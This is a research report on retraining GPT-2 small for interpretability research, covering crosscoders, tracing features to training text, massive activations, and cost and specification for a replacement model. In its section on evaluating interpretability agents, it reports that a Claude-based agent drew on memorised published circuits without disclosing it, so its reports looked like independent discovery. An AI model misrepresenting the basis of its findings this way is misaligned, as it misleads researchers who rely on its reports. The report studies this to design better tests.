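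Features might differ individually and still be arranged alike. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired features from different models by correlation, then tested whether features that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other. The arrangements were much more alike than with random pairings, especially in the middle layers. But the researchers had removed pairs that responded to punctuation and pairs with no top token in common before this test, so the result applies to the features that match best.

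A crosscoder avoids pairing altogether. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models' activations for the same tokens. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) explains that each feature has one coefficient but a separate direction for each model, and that training pushes a direction towards zero length if that model doesn't use the feature. Researchers can then list the features that only one model has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with 100 million pairs of activations. The same method should work for GPT-2 small and llm.c's model, but a crosscoder also starts from random weights, so it would need several seeds too.

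### Has anyone trained an autoencoder on a retrained GPT-2?

There seems to be no public sparse autoencoder for a nanoGPT, llm.c or speedrun model. The most promising lead is a training log that davidquarel uploaded to Hugging Face. It describes 24 autoencoders trained on text from FineWeb-Edu, two for each of the 12 layers of a model called "gpt2".

The model's weights are probably OpenAI's, although the log doesn't show where they came from. "gpt2" is the usual name for OpenAI's weights on Hugging Face, and the vocabulary in the log has 50,257 entries, while nanoGPT and its relatives usually pad theirs to 50,304. Neither clue is conclusive, and a retrained model also has 50,257 entries if someone has removed the padding.

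An autoencoder's training text doesn't show whose weights were used either, because it often differs from the model's own training text. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes similar dictionaries for GPT-2 small trained on 100 million tokens of FineWeb. Some pages identify the weights more clearly. *SAE*, a Hugging Face page for an autoencoder on layer 8, names both OpenAI's weights and OpenWebText, and Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists several sets of autoencoders under OpenAI's name.

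### What shared features would mean

Researchers disagree about what shared features reveal. Gurnee and colleagues think that whatever recurs across models is likely to be more fundamental, so researchers should study it first. On this view, two models trained on English learn many of the same features because those features help predict the text. Paulo and Belrose prefer to treat an autoencoder's dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model really uses.

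A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues supports the first view. They trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the features had convincing automatic explanations, but hardly any were stable. Autoencoder training can therefore produce features that look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing, but it doesn't seem to produce the same ones each time.

Features that are stable across dictionary seeds could still be peculiar to one model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. In most settings, more than half the features shared by two seeds were single neurons of the model. A dictionary of a million features had only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons after accounting for sign. Such features recur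 because both dictionaries describe the same neurons. A retrained model has mostly different neurons, so these features could be stable in the original and absent from llm.c's model. The problem is probably smaller for autoencoders on the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

For the original and an llm.c model, the two views predict different things:

| | If shared features reflect the text | If they are largely a product of the method |
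|---|---|---|
| Features that are stable in the original | Most have a partner in llm.c's model | Many have no partner there |
| Features missing from llm.c's model | Mostly concern text that FineWeb has less of than WebText | Show no clear pattern in subject |
| A different *k* or dictionary size | The same features match | Different features match |

To test these predictions, a researcher could train five autoencoders on each model with the same settings and text, then find which of the original's stable features have a close match in llm.c's model. Comparing the original's five autoencoders with each other would show how high the correlations can be when the model hasn't changed. Training a second llm.c model with a different seed would show how many features fail to reappear because of the random start alone.

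The Pythia results suggest that the first view will hold for simple features, such as those for single words. It is much less certain to hold for features that represent broader themes, which are usually the ones researchers most want to carry over.

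## What can be studied in a retrained GPT-2 that cannot be studied in the original?

OpenAI's weights are the end product of a single training run that nobody outside the company can inspect or repeat. Anyone who retrains the model can look up which data it was trained on at each step, watch a circuit form, and change one part of the training setup to measure the effect. A retrained model is also useful for testing AI agents that do interpretability research, because the agents may have memorised the published findings about the original. Researchers have already done some of this on GPT-2-sized models, although they have more often measured losses and weights than circuits.

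### Tracing a behaviour to the training text

A researcher who finds a neuron that fires on an odd string can count how often the string occurs in a retrained model's training text. The FineWeb sample used to train llm.c's model takes up 20 gigabytes as tokens, and a laptop with a fast drive can scan it in under a minute. A name is tokenized differently at the start of a line than after a space, so a search over tokens can miss some occurrences. Turning the tokens back into text first avoids this problem.

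A researcher can also use a string's position in the training data to find when the model learned from it. The program from Karpathy's lecture reads its files from beginning to end, 524,288 tokens at a time, so the three-billionth token falls in about step 5,722. The researcher can save the weights just before and just after that step and measure how the model's predictions for the string change. The effect of one step will be small, since a FineWeb batch holds about 750 documents, but if the string occurs 50 times, the researcher can average 50 such comparisons.

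nanoGPT's random starting points make this harder, because over its full run it reads each passage about 33 times, at scattered steps. In a shorter run, some text never comes up at all. If nanoGPT drew only as many tokens as the file contains, it would miss about 37% of them and read others several times. Someone tracing a behaviour in such a model has to log the starting points, or regenerate them from the seed, to know what the model actually read.

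Counting how often a string appears in the training data shows only that it was there. To test whether particular documents caused a behaviour, a researcher has to remove them, retrain the model and compare the two versions. The researcher also needs a control run with the same number of randomly chosen documents removed, since removing any text changes the model a little.

Deleting documents from the file also changes the rest of the run. Removing a FineWeb document shifts all the text after it by about 700 tokens on average, so every later sequence starts and ends at a different point in the text. Overwriting the document with unrelated text of the same length leaves the other batches unchanged.

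Researchers can add text to the training data to measure how much exposure a behaviour needs. They could write sentences about an invented person, insert them 10, 100 or 1,000 times in different runs, and check how many insertions it takes for a neuron or an autoencoder feature to respond to the name. One run can include many invented subjects if they are unrelated.

These methods suit narrow behaviours best. A model retrained without any sentences like the one about Mary and John would probably still develop the name-completion circuit. Merullo and colleagues found that most of that circuit's heads are also used in a second task in GPT-2 medium, so many other kinds of text would presumably still train those heads.

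### Why exact replay is difficult

Ideally, the second run would repeat the first exactly, apart from the missing documents, but fixing the seed isn't always enough. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, trained models on two clusters with different GPUs. Their training program assigns text to the GPUs in turn, so changing the number of GPUs changes which sequences share a batch, even with the same seed, text and batch size. They therefore split every run of their largest model across two GPUs.

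That left differences in rounding. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it does the subtraction first. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the hardware and software version and sometimes changes from one run to the next. A difference in the last digit slightly alters the next update, and the gap can grow over thousands of steps. Thomas's weights were bit-for-bit identical on a second machine, so exact replay is possible on at least some set-ups.

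Exact replay is of limited help with questions of cause and effect. Once the model trains on the first replaced document, its weights differ from those of the first run, and that difference can grow in the same way as a rounding error. A single pair of runs therefore mixes the effect of the text with chance, so a researcher needs several seeds of each version. Zhou and colleagues trained ten settings of a 1.17-billion-parameter model with three seeds each, and the validation losses within a setting differed by up to 0.0085. Removing a few hundred documents would almost certainly change the average loss by less than that. A better approach is to measure the behaviour itself, such as the probability the model gives to the next token of the string.

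Exact replay is more useful for filling gaps between saved checkpoints. If a head appears between steps 4,000 and 4,200, a researcher can restart from the step-4,000 checkpoint and save the weights every ten steps.

### Watching a mechanism form

To follow a circuit through training, a researcher runs the same measurements on every checkpoint. For the name-completion task, these would be the logit difference and each head's attention to the previous token, the repeated name and the remaining name. The order in which the circuit's parts appear is evidence about how they depend on each other. If the S-inhibition heads formed before any head could detect the repeated name, that would be strong evidence against Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit for that model.

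In Pythia, previous-token heads appeared after about 2 billion training tokens and induction heads after roughly 2 to 5 billion. These token counts correspond to steps 3,800 to 9,500 of llm.c's 19,552, which suggests looking for the same heads there. However, Pythia's batches were about four times as large, so the heads might form earlier or later in llm.c's model if the number of updates matters more than the amount of text. Training the same model with two batch sizes would test this.

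Existing checkpoints are of limited help. Zhang's $27 model comes with snapshots from early in training and after each 10-billion-token pass. Unless the early snapshots extend past the first few billion tokens, the checkpoints can't be used to study how anything forms between 2 and 5 billion tokens.

#### Singular values during training

The most detailed study of training in speedrun-style GPT-2 models tracked weights and did not look for circuits. Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences divided each matrix's singular values by their sum and measured how far these proportions moved at each step, using Euclidean distance.

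In GPT-2 small, these movements peaked at about 0.01 in the first 1,000 steps, while the validation loss fell from around 10 to around 4. They then dropped to about 0.0001, and the loss improved slowly. When the researchers cut the learning rate tenfold at steps 10,200 and 15,300, the movements shrank at once and the loss started to fall again. The researchers saw the same timing in GPT-2 medium and in two larger models of Meta's LLaMA design, which they trained on another web collection. In all four models, the proportions were close to their final values long before the weights were.

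Part of that last result comes from measuring closeness with cosine similarity. Singular values are positive and listed from largest to smallest, so any two lists look fairly similar. The lists (1, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.93, whereas two unrelated weight matrices would score near 0. The movement per step doesn't have this flaw, but small movements can add up over 18,000 steps, so the two measurements are more convincing together.

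Zhang and colleagues also proved that the proportions must settle, and that the loss can then fall only slowly. The proof covers a one-layer, one-head transformer with no MLP, trained with plain gradient descent, and it assumes that the weights grow at every step. This setting is very different from GPT-2 small trained with AdamW and weight decay, so the timing in the real models is better evidence than the theorem. It would be easy to run the name-completion measurements on checkpoints from the same recipe and see whether the heads form before or after the proportions settle.

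#### A large number at the first token

Another experiment followed one unusually large activation in GPT-2 small. When the first token is the end-of-document marker, entry 447 of its 768-number residual vector reaches about 3,000, while activations at later positions are typically about a hundred times smaller. Later tokens attend heavily to this first token. In *the curious case of the bos token*, a LessWrong post, ClassicLarry traced most of the increase to the MLP in layer 2. We can find where the large value arises from the final weights, but not how it grew during training.

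To see how GPT-2 small's large activations develop, ClassicLarry adapted nanoGPT and trained the model from scratch on OpenWebText. The large activations appeared over the first 10 billion tokens, but the run went wrong after about 8 billion, when the loss and the largest activation rose sharply and attention to the first token faded. Two more runs from a checkpoint at about 6 billion tokens had the same problem. ClassicLarry suggests a coding error, a fragile learning rate or an unlucky start as possible causes, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the activations grow in a healthy run.

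ClassicLarry also trained OpenAI's own weights further, and the activation fell from 3,000 to 1,000, possibly because the optimizer's running averages restarted from zero. OpenAI published the weights without those averages, so nobody can resume the original run exactly, even with the original training text.

### Changing one thing and training again

Researchers can remove a head or replace an activation in the original model to find out what the trained model relies on. To find out whether another model could have learned to do without it, they need a new training run.

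#### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median for its layer. The paper reports such activations in many language models, but in GPT-2 they appear only at the first token.

The researchers first studied finished models. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, setting four of these activations to zero cut the average score on five multiple-choice tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values gave a score of 68.94%. The model therefore needs a large constant there, but the exact values carry almost no information about the text.

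The researchers suspected that attention heads need a constant term that does not depend on the text. Ordinary attention has no parameter for this, so the model builds one out of the first token. To test the idea, they gave each head an extra learned key *k′* and an extra learned value *v′*. A head at position *i* compares its query with *k′* as well as with the keys of the earlier tokens, and its output becomes

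*output(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) vⱼ + a′(i) v′*,

where *a(i, j)* is the attention weight on token *j* and *a′(i)* is the weight on the extra key. A head with nothing useful to do can put its attention there. With 64-dimensional keys and values, this adds 18,432 parameters to GPT-2 small, about 0.015% of the total.

They trained three small GPT-2 models for 50,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens each.

| Version | Validation result | Massive activations |
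|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 3.04 | Present |
| An extra learned token before every text | 3.04 | Present |
| An extra key and value in each head | 3.04 | Absent |

Sun and colleagues label the figure of 3.04 as perplexity, but it is about the right size for a loss in nats. All three models predicted text equally well, so GPT-2 doesn't need massive activations to reach this loss. The second version is a useful control because its extra token also gives the model somewhere to put spare attention. Massive activations still appeared in that version, so adding a token isn't enough to prevent them.

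The experiment used one model per version, each trained on a fifth as much text as llm.c's run. Chance is unlikely to explain why such an extreme value disappeared, but single runs can't rule out a small difference in loss between the versions. At llm.c's price per token, training all three models would have cost about $12.

ClassicLarry tried a related change, which replaces the first token's residual vector after each MLP with a learned vector. The learned values stayed between −3 and 3 throughout training, but later tokens still attended substantially to the first token. The loss fell below 3 within 14 billion tokens, but the baseline failed, so that figure is hard to judge. A simple version of the idea later helped set a speedrun record of 171 seconds.

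Attention sinks, tokens that receive heavy attention regardless of their meaning, can occur without massive activations. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* offers a theory of why extra keys and values, gates and normalisation layers can remove the activations while largely keeping the sinks. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* finds that the two usually occur together because of the normalisation before each attention and MLP part, which GPT-2 also uses. When the researchers removed it, the two no longer occurred together. Someone studying only OpenAI's weights would have seen both at the first token and could reasonably have taken them for one mechanism.

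#### How much good text to mix in

Zhou and colleagues changed the training text and kept the model the same. They used a speedrun script from October 2024, which trains GPT-2 with rotary positions and the Muon optimizer, in five sizes from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters. They mixed FineWeb with either WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles, or abstracts from the medical database PubMed. The WikiText and PubMed sets each have only about 120 million tokens, so they are repeated several times during training.

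They wanted to know what share of the training tokens should come from the small collection, and whether a short run could predict the best share for a long one. For each run length, they tried shares in steps of five percentage points and measured the loss on held-out WikiText or PubMed. The table has the WikiText results for the 124-million-parameter model.

| Tokens in the run | Best share of WikiText | Passes through WikiText at that share | Best share after shrinking WikiText in proportion |
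|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 15% |
| 468 million | 75% | 3.0 | 15% |
| 935 million | 60% | 4.8 | 20% |
| 1.87 billion | 45% | 7.2 | 25% |
| 3.74 billion | 35% | 11.2 | 35% |

Training on pure WikiText looks best in the shortest run because the model reads the dataset only twice. In the longest run, the model would read it 32 times, and web text becomes more useful than further repetition. Shrinking WikiText by the same factor as the run matched the long run's number of repetitions and reduced the shortest run's error in estimating the best share of WikiText from 65 percentage points to 20.

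The paper emphasises its result for the 1.17-billion-parameter model, where the error fell from 85 points to 10. The case for the method is weaker at GPT-2 small's size. Extrapolating from the two shortest uncontrolled runs came within about 3 points of the right share, while the version with matched repetition was still 20 points off. For the 30-million-parameter model, matching the repetitions made the shortest run's prediction worse. The researchers think small models need more varied text than a sixteenth of WikiText, which is only about 7 million tokens.

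The study mostly ran each setting once, always with seed 42, and results for neighbouring shares were sometimes too close to tell apart. It measured only loss, so it doesn't show whether repetition changes circuits or features. Its warning about repetition still applies to anyone who adds text to the training data to study a mechanism. A model sees a thousand inserted sentences once each in llm.c's single pass and about 33 times each in nanoGPT's full run, so a result from the shorter run may not hold in the longer one, even with the same training file.

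### Testing methods on a model nobody has described

AI agents can now run some interpretability experiments, and the natural way to check them is to see whether they rediscover a published circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tests this on six tasks, four of them in models from the GPT-2 family. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the components in a circuit and 20 example prompts, and had to work out what each component does. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations and read off which words a component promotes. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

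The agent came fairly close to the published answers, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go. The researchers then asked Claude about the name-completion circuit without giving it any experiments. It listed the heads by number, including the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and all four S-inhibition heads. GPT-5, which served only as the judge, also listed heads from memory. It got 9.6 and 9.9 right but gave 7.6 and 7.9 as the S-inhibition heads, and only 7.9 is in Wang and colleagues' list.

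During its analysis, the agent never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the published terms. Someone who read only its reports could easily have believed that it had discovered the circuit.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers corrupted its results by mixing each true result with a randomly reordered copy of itself, in the proportions *1 − α* and *α*. Accuracy barely changed at the lower levels of noise they tried, then fell sharply once *α* passed 0.7. The fall means that the agent did use its experiments. Accuracy may have held up at lower noise because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because it could still see the pattern through the noise.

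#### How much a retrained model helps

Head numbers memorized from the original GPT-2 small do not apply to a model trained from a new seed, so an agent that calls head 9.9 a name mover in one of the Stanford retrainings without evidence will usually be wrong.

Researchers can renumber the heads without retraining by shuffling them within each layer of OpenAI's own model. All the published answers for the original still apply to the shuffled model under the new numbering. Retraining is worth doing only if it also changes something that shuffling can't, such as how many heads do each job and in which layers.

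The agent can still rely on the kinds of heads it expects to find. The version of the name-completion circuit that Haklay and colleagues used has 18 heads in six classes, which matches Wang and colleagues' circuit without the eight backup heads. A rule that calls every head in layers 0 to 3 a duplicate-token head, those in layers 4 to 6 induction heads, those in layers 7 and 8 S-inhibition heads, and all later ones name movers labels 14 of the 18 correctly without any experiments. The rule was written with the answers in view, but an agent that has memorised the paper has the same advantage. The rule would probably do quite well on the Stanford models too, where the best pair always had one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10.

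Claude can make a good guess about a circuit without remembering a published one, partly because attention heads commonly do only a few things. On a task about tracking which object is in which box, Claude said it didn't know of a published circuit, then described an algorithm broadly like the published one.

Running the same agent under four conditions would show how much each kind of prior knowledge contributes.

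| Model given to the agent | What it could still get from memory |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weights | Head numbers, layers and kinds of heads |
| OpenAI's weights with the heads shuffled within layers | Layers and kinds of heads |
| A fresh retraining | Kinds of heads and roughly where they sit |
| A fresh retraining with fully scrambled results | The same, so any remaining accuracy comes from guessing |

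Retraining can also change the right answer to a question about the model. Recent speedrun models, for example, may have no previous-token heads. If so, an agent that reports them is repeating published findings about GPT-2 instead of examining the model. Sun and colleagues' third GPT-2 would provide the same test for massive activations, which it lacks but which an agent that knows GPT-2 well would expect to find.

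A new model costs about $20, but the harder problem is working out its circuit by hand, which can take experts weeks and has to be done before anyone can grade an agent on it. Published circuit analyses also contain mistakes. Haklay and colleagues checked a head in Pythia-160M that an earlier paper had labelled a previous-token head, and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples.

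They therefore propose a score that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swap the weights that decide where the two heads attend, then separately the weights that decide what the heads copy, and average the two effects to get a distance between the heads. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads are closer to their own group than to the others. On the name-completion circuit in the original GPT-2, the published grouping scored 0.21, random groupings −0.28 and the agent's groupings 0.03 on average.

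The score would work on a retrained model without further research, but it checks only whether the groups are coherent, not whether the agent described them correctly. It tracked agreement with the published groups well in GPT-2 small (rank correlation 0.74) but hardly at all for the same task in Pythia-160M (0.03). It is probably best used as a first filter before a person checks the explanations.

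An answer key also stops being useful once language models memorise it. The paper by He and colleagues lists the important heads in the five Stanford models, so future language models may memorise those as well. A group that wants to keep testing agents would have to train models from new seeds and withhold the results.

### A budget for ten seeds

Ten llm.c-style models with 100 checkpoints each would be enough for most of these experiments. The table is based on llm.c's price of about $20 per run and GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters.

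| Item | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Training at the May 2024 price | 10 runs × $20 | $200 |
| Training at the rate of Zhang's 2026 run | 10 runs × $6.75 | about $68 |
| Weights, four bytes per parameter | 10 × 100 × 0.5 GB | 500 GB |
| Weights, two bytes per parameter | 10 × 100 × 0.25 GB | 250 GB |
| Weights plus AdamW's running averages | 10 × 100 × 1.5 GB | 1.5 TB |

Saving the running averages at every tenth checkpoint would be enough for most purposes and bring the total to about 600 GB. Storing each parameter in two bytes is fine for measuring behaviour but risky for comparing neighbouring steps, because rounding can change a weight of 0.05 by up to about 0.00012. A single step at the peak learning rate changes it by about 0.0006 at most, and the updates get much smaller towards the end of the run.

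The model changes fastest early in training, so checkpoints should be closer together then. One reasonable schedule saves the weights at initialization, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then about every 214 steps (112 million tokens), for a total of 100 checkpoints.

The analysis also takes little compute. Patching each of the 144 heads in turn on 2,000 name-completion sentences, at all 1,000 checkpoints, takes 288 million forward passes, each on a sentence of fewer than 20 tokens. That is under 6 billion tokens, fewer than one of the ten training runs processes, and patching doesn't need a backward pass.

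Ten seeds are enough to find mechanisms that training produces nearly every time, but not to prove that training always produces them. A circuit that forms in three-quarters of runs would still appear in all ten about 6% of the time. Testing a controlled change, such as different training text or an altered attention layer, requires another ten seeds, which doubles the cost to about $400 and the storage for weights to a terabyte. By far the largest expense is staff time for designing the measurements and checking the results.

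## Why do most studies still use the original, and what would a replacement need?

Most studies still use the original GPT-2 small because researchers have already built tools for its exact weights, and those tools don't work on any others. To replace it, a retrained model would need to come with much more than its final weights, and no existing one does. Some people think the field should move to larger open models instead of replacing GPT-2 small.

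### Tools and results for OpenAI's weights

The published circuits refer to heads by number, so they describe a single set of weights. The same is true of the sparse autoencoders. In early 2024 Joseph Bloom released an autoencoder with 24,576 features for the residual stream at each of the 12 layers. Together these autoencoders have about 453 million parameters, more than three times as many as the model. The site Neuronpedia has a page for each feature, with a label written by a language model.

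Later that year, OpenAI released a second set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, along with their code and a program for browsing the features. The accompanying paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), focused mainly on GPT-4, OpenAI's much larger model, on which the team trained an autoencoder with 16 million features. Outsiders can't run GPT-4, but they can test the method on GPT-2 small.

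There are also transcoders, the dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained them on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. Suppose a feature in an early layer has activation *z* and adds to the residual stream along direction *d*, and a feature in a later layer responds to direction *e*. The early feature's direct contribution to the later one is

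*z × (d · e)*.

Only *z* depends on the text. If *d · e* is 0.4, an activation of 3 contributes 1.2 and an activation of 0 contributes nothing, but *d · e* is 0.4 for every input. Researchers can therefore learn something about a feature from the weights alone. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared the direction of one first-layer feature with every row of the embedding matrix, the best matches included the surname endings "kowski" and "chenko".

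"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" uses transcoders to re-examine the greater-than circuit, which other researchers had already mapped in GPT-2 small. The earlier results provided a check on the new method, so each published circuit makes GPT-2 small more useful to later researchers. Researchers working on a retrained model would have to train new transcoders before they could start.

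Teaching material adds to the original's advantage. *Model Selection Guide*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends GPT-2 small for learning the basics, for autoencoder research and for quick prototypes, because it has many tutorials and ready-made autoencoders and runs without a GPU.

### Why researchers chose it in 2026

Several papers from 2026 still use the original GPT-2 small. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) searches for circuits among autoencoder features, with 32,768 features at each of the 12 layers, using 8,551 grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) trains new autoencoders on GPT-2 small and two other small models. For GPT-2 small, it uses a copy of OpenWebText already split into GPT-2's tokens.

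*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) justifies its choice of GPT-2 small by comparing it to the white mice of biology, since the model is small and open and results from it should transfer easily to most language models. The paper also cites precise control over training, but that is a reason to retrain GPT-2's design rather than use OpenAI's finished weights, which offer no such control.

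*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives the clearest account of why a study would use the original. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for autoencoder features that fire when GPT-2 small fails at name completion. They wanted a task with a one-word answer that the model sometimes gets wrong, and a published circuit to compare with. They loaded the model with TransformerLens and used Bloom's autoencoder for layer 8, partly because Neuronpedia's labels for that layer are among the most thorough. The main run and its analysis took about twenty minutes on a laptop.

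The model failed on 61 of 300 sentences. One feature, labeled "cryptographic keys", was about 56 times more active on the failures than on the successes. It fired almost only on the 45 sentences in which someone hands over "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those and was right on 92.5% of the rest. Deleting the feature didn't help, as the model went from three correct answers on those 45 sentences to two. This is evidence against the explanation suggested by the label, that the idea of encryption was interfering with the task.

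The scoring rule may explain part of the failure. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as right only if the model's first word was the correct name. After "gave the keys to", a word such as "the" is also natural but would count as a failure, even if the model preferred Mary to John. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, which could be one reason they measured 99.3%.

To run the same study on a retrained model, researchers would have had to train a new autoencoder and label its 24,576 features before starting the twenty-minute analysis. Ready-made labels can also mislead, though, and the explanation suggested by the label used here turned out to be wrong.

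### Should researchers move to larger models instead?

Current AI systems follow instructions and often reason at length before answering, and GPT-2 small does neither. Researchers who want to understand those systems may see little point in replacing it with another weak model. *Model Selection Guide* recommends Pythia models with 410 million or 1 billion parameters for serious research, because they come with training checkpoints, and models with at least 2.8 billion parameters for studying how facts are recalled. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also propose moving to Google's Gemma models, since their own code works with any model that has a suitable autoencoder.

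Larger models now have many of these tools. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers mostly validate new autoencoder methods on models with one or two billion parameters before scaling up. Above 10 billion parameters, the main open collections of autoencoders are Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, both for Gemma models. GPT-2 small is therefore no longer the only convenient choice for studies that need ready-made autoencoders.

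But Gemma doesn't solve the problems that make people want to retrain GPT-2 small. Google publishes its weights without the training text, so nobody outside the company can look up the text a feature was learned from or retrain the model without that text. Autoencoders for Gemma also take more compute to train. Gao and colleagues found that at a fixed number of active features, a larger model needs a larger autoencoder to reach the same reconstruction error.

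Pythia is a stronger alternative to a retrained GPT-2, because its training text and checkpoints are public and some sizes have several seeds. Researchers who only want to watch a mechanism form can use Pythia without training anything. Testing the effect of removing some documents or changing the attention layers requires a new run, and its cost depends heavily on the model's size and the length of training. Willison relays Karpathy's estimate of about $2,000 for a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, a hundred times the price of llm.c's run.

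Low cost is a reason to use any small model, though, and a short training run of a Pythia-style model with 124 million parameters should cost about as much as llm.c's. The advantage of GPT-2's design is that researchers can compare their results with years of work on the original. In each Pythia layer, the attention part and the MLP receive the same input, while in GPT-2 the MLP also receives the attention part's output. A group that doesn't need the comparison has little reason to prefer a retrained GPT-2.

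Other researchers have built even smaller models specifically for testing interpretability methods. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses five-layer models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They are useful for checking a method against known answers, but the paper says that models this small can't handle world knowledge, abstract reasoning or long-range dependencies. GPT-2 small, which was trained on ordinary web text, at least has some world knowledge.

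### Why no retrained model has become the standard

Switching models is a coordination problem because every research group would benefit if all of them switched together, but none gains by going first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tools and results for the original are worth 10 points to each group, and that open training data and checkpoints are worth 4. A group that switches alone gives up 10 to gain 4. If every group switched and rebuilt the tools together, each would have 14.

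Download counts suggest that hardly anyone has switched from the original. ulmentflam's model, which comes from a port of llm.c, had 270 downloads in a month, and submarat's, which lists interpretability among its intended uses, had 66. The original had 10.1 million, for all purposes. Zhang's page has no count.

The counts leave out people who train their own copy from Karpathy's code. Two groups that do this get models with the same design but different weights. They can compare losses, but they would need to use the same weights to share a catalogue of heads and features.

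The speedrun's model also keeps changing. Entrants set 77 records in about 22 months, so a group that spent six months on one script would publish its results some 20 records later. *Modded-NanoGPT* defines the contest as a search for the fastest training algorithm, so the organisers have no reason to freeze the architecture. Researchers can pick an old script, but they have picked different ones. Zhou and colleagues used one from October 2024, while the most detailed walkthrough covers a version from about June 2025.

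### A specification for a replacement

The release would need a permanent version number for both the code and the weights. The model page *gpt2 124m fineweb fp8 mojo* has had two sets of weights under one name, because its maker found a bug that had apparently left the biases at zero and trained the model again. The earlier weights are still in the page's history, but a paper that gives only the name could refer to either model. The bug would have been easy to miss, because GPT-2 trains well without biases. suzyahyah similarly aimed to find good settings for a baseline and then freeze them.

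Users also need to confirm that they have the same training text in the same order. *reproducing gpt2* gives an exact count of 9,035,582,198 training tokens for OpenWebText. This is a useful first check, but the count would stay the same if the documents were shuffled. A hash, a short code computed from a file, would change if one token were changed or moved. With files of 100 million tokens, the FineWeb sample would need about a hundred hashes. The release should also record which tokens the model read at each step.

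Five seeds seem a reasonable minimum, and ten would be better. One of the trained models should be the reference that everyone builds tools for, and the others would show whether a finding depends on the seed.

A replacement should include frequent checkpoints from early in training. submarat reports that an induction head formed in layer 11 within the first 2 billion tokens. That layer is surprisingly late, since the induction heads in the original's name-completion circuit are around layer 5. But submarat published only the final weights, so nobody else can study how that head developed without training the model again.

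A replacement should have the same architecture as GPT-2, including the biases. A good way to test this, which Zhang used, is to load OpenAI's weights into the training code and compare the logits. The largest difference Zhang found was 0.000069. Small deviations are acceptable if the release documents them. For example, submarat's model uses the exact GELU function, while the original uses an approximation that differs from it by less than 0.001.

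The makers should run the replacement and the original through the same evaluation program and publish the scores. The evaluation should include name completion, and the makers should publish its full list of sentences and scoring rule, because the sentences about keys show how much one object can change the result.

The last item is an autoencoder for every layer of the reference model. Bloom needed about three hours to train one on 300 million tokens, so 12 would take 36 GPU-hours, or about $124 at the 2024 price of an H100. New autoencoders could also improve on the old ones by training on longer passages. Bloom used passages of 128 tokens, and other researchers found that his autoencoders reconstruct activations much less well further into a text. Gao and colleagues used only 64 tokens, although GPT-2 can read 1,024. Labelling would be the larger job, since 12 autoencoders of Bloom's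 size have almost 295,000 features.

### How the existing models score

| Requirement | nanoGPT | llm.c | Zhang's DCLM model | Speedrun model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No | Partly: ulmentflam's, from a port | Yes, in a custom format | No agreed set |
| Fixed code version | Partly: users must name one | Partly: users must name one | Partly: public code, no version named | Partly: one script per record |
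| Data order and hashes | Partly: exact token count, random order | Partly: known token count | Partly: public text | Partly: the rules fix the token stream |
| Several seeds | No | No | No | Partly: many runs, but only logs |
| Dense early checkpoints | No | No | Partly: a few snapshots | No |
| GPT-2's architecture | Nearly: no biases by default | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published evaluations | Loss only | Loss and HellaSwag | Six benchmarks, next to the original's scores | Loss only |
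| Ready-made autoencoders | None known | None known | None known | None known |

Zhang's model meets more of the requirements than the other three. It needs custom code, but OpenAI's weights already load into that code, so reversing that conversion should produce a standard file. Four more seeds at $27 each and one set of autoencoders would add roughly $230 in computing costs. The five Stanford models from 2021 already have the seeds and saved checkpoints that Zhang's lacks, but they rescale the attention scores and also seem to have no public autoencoders.
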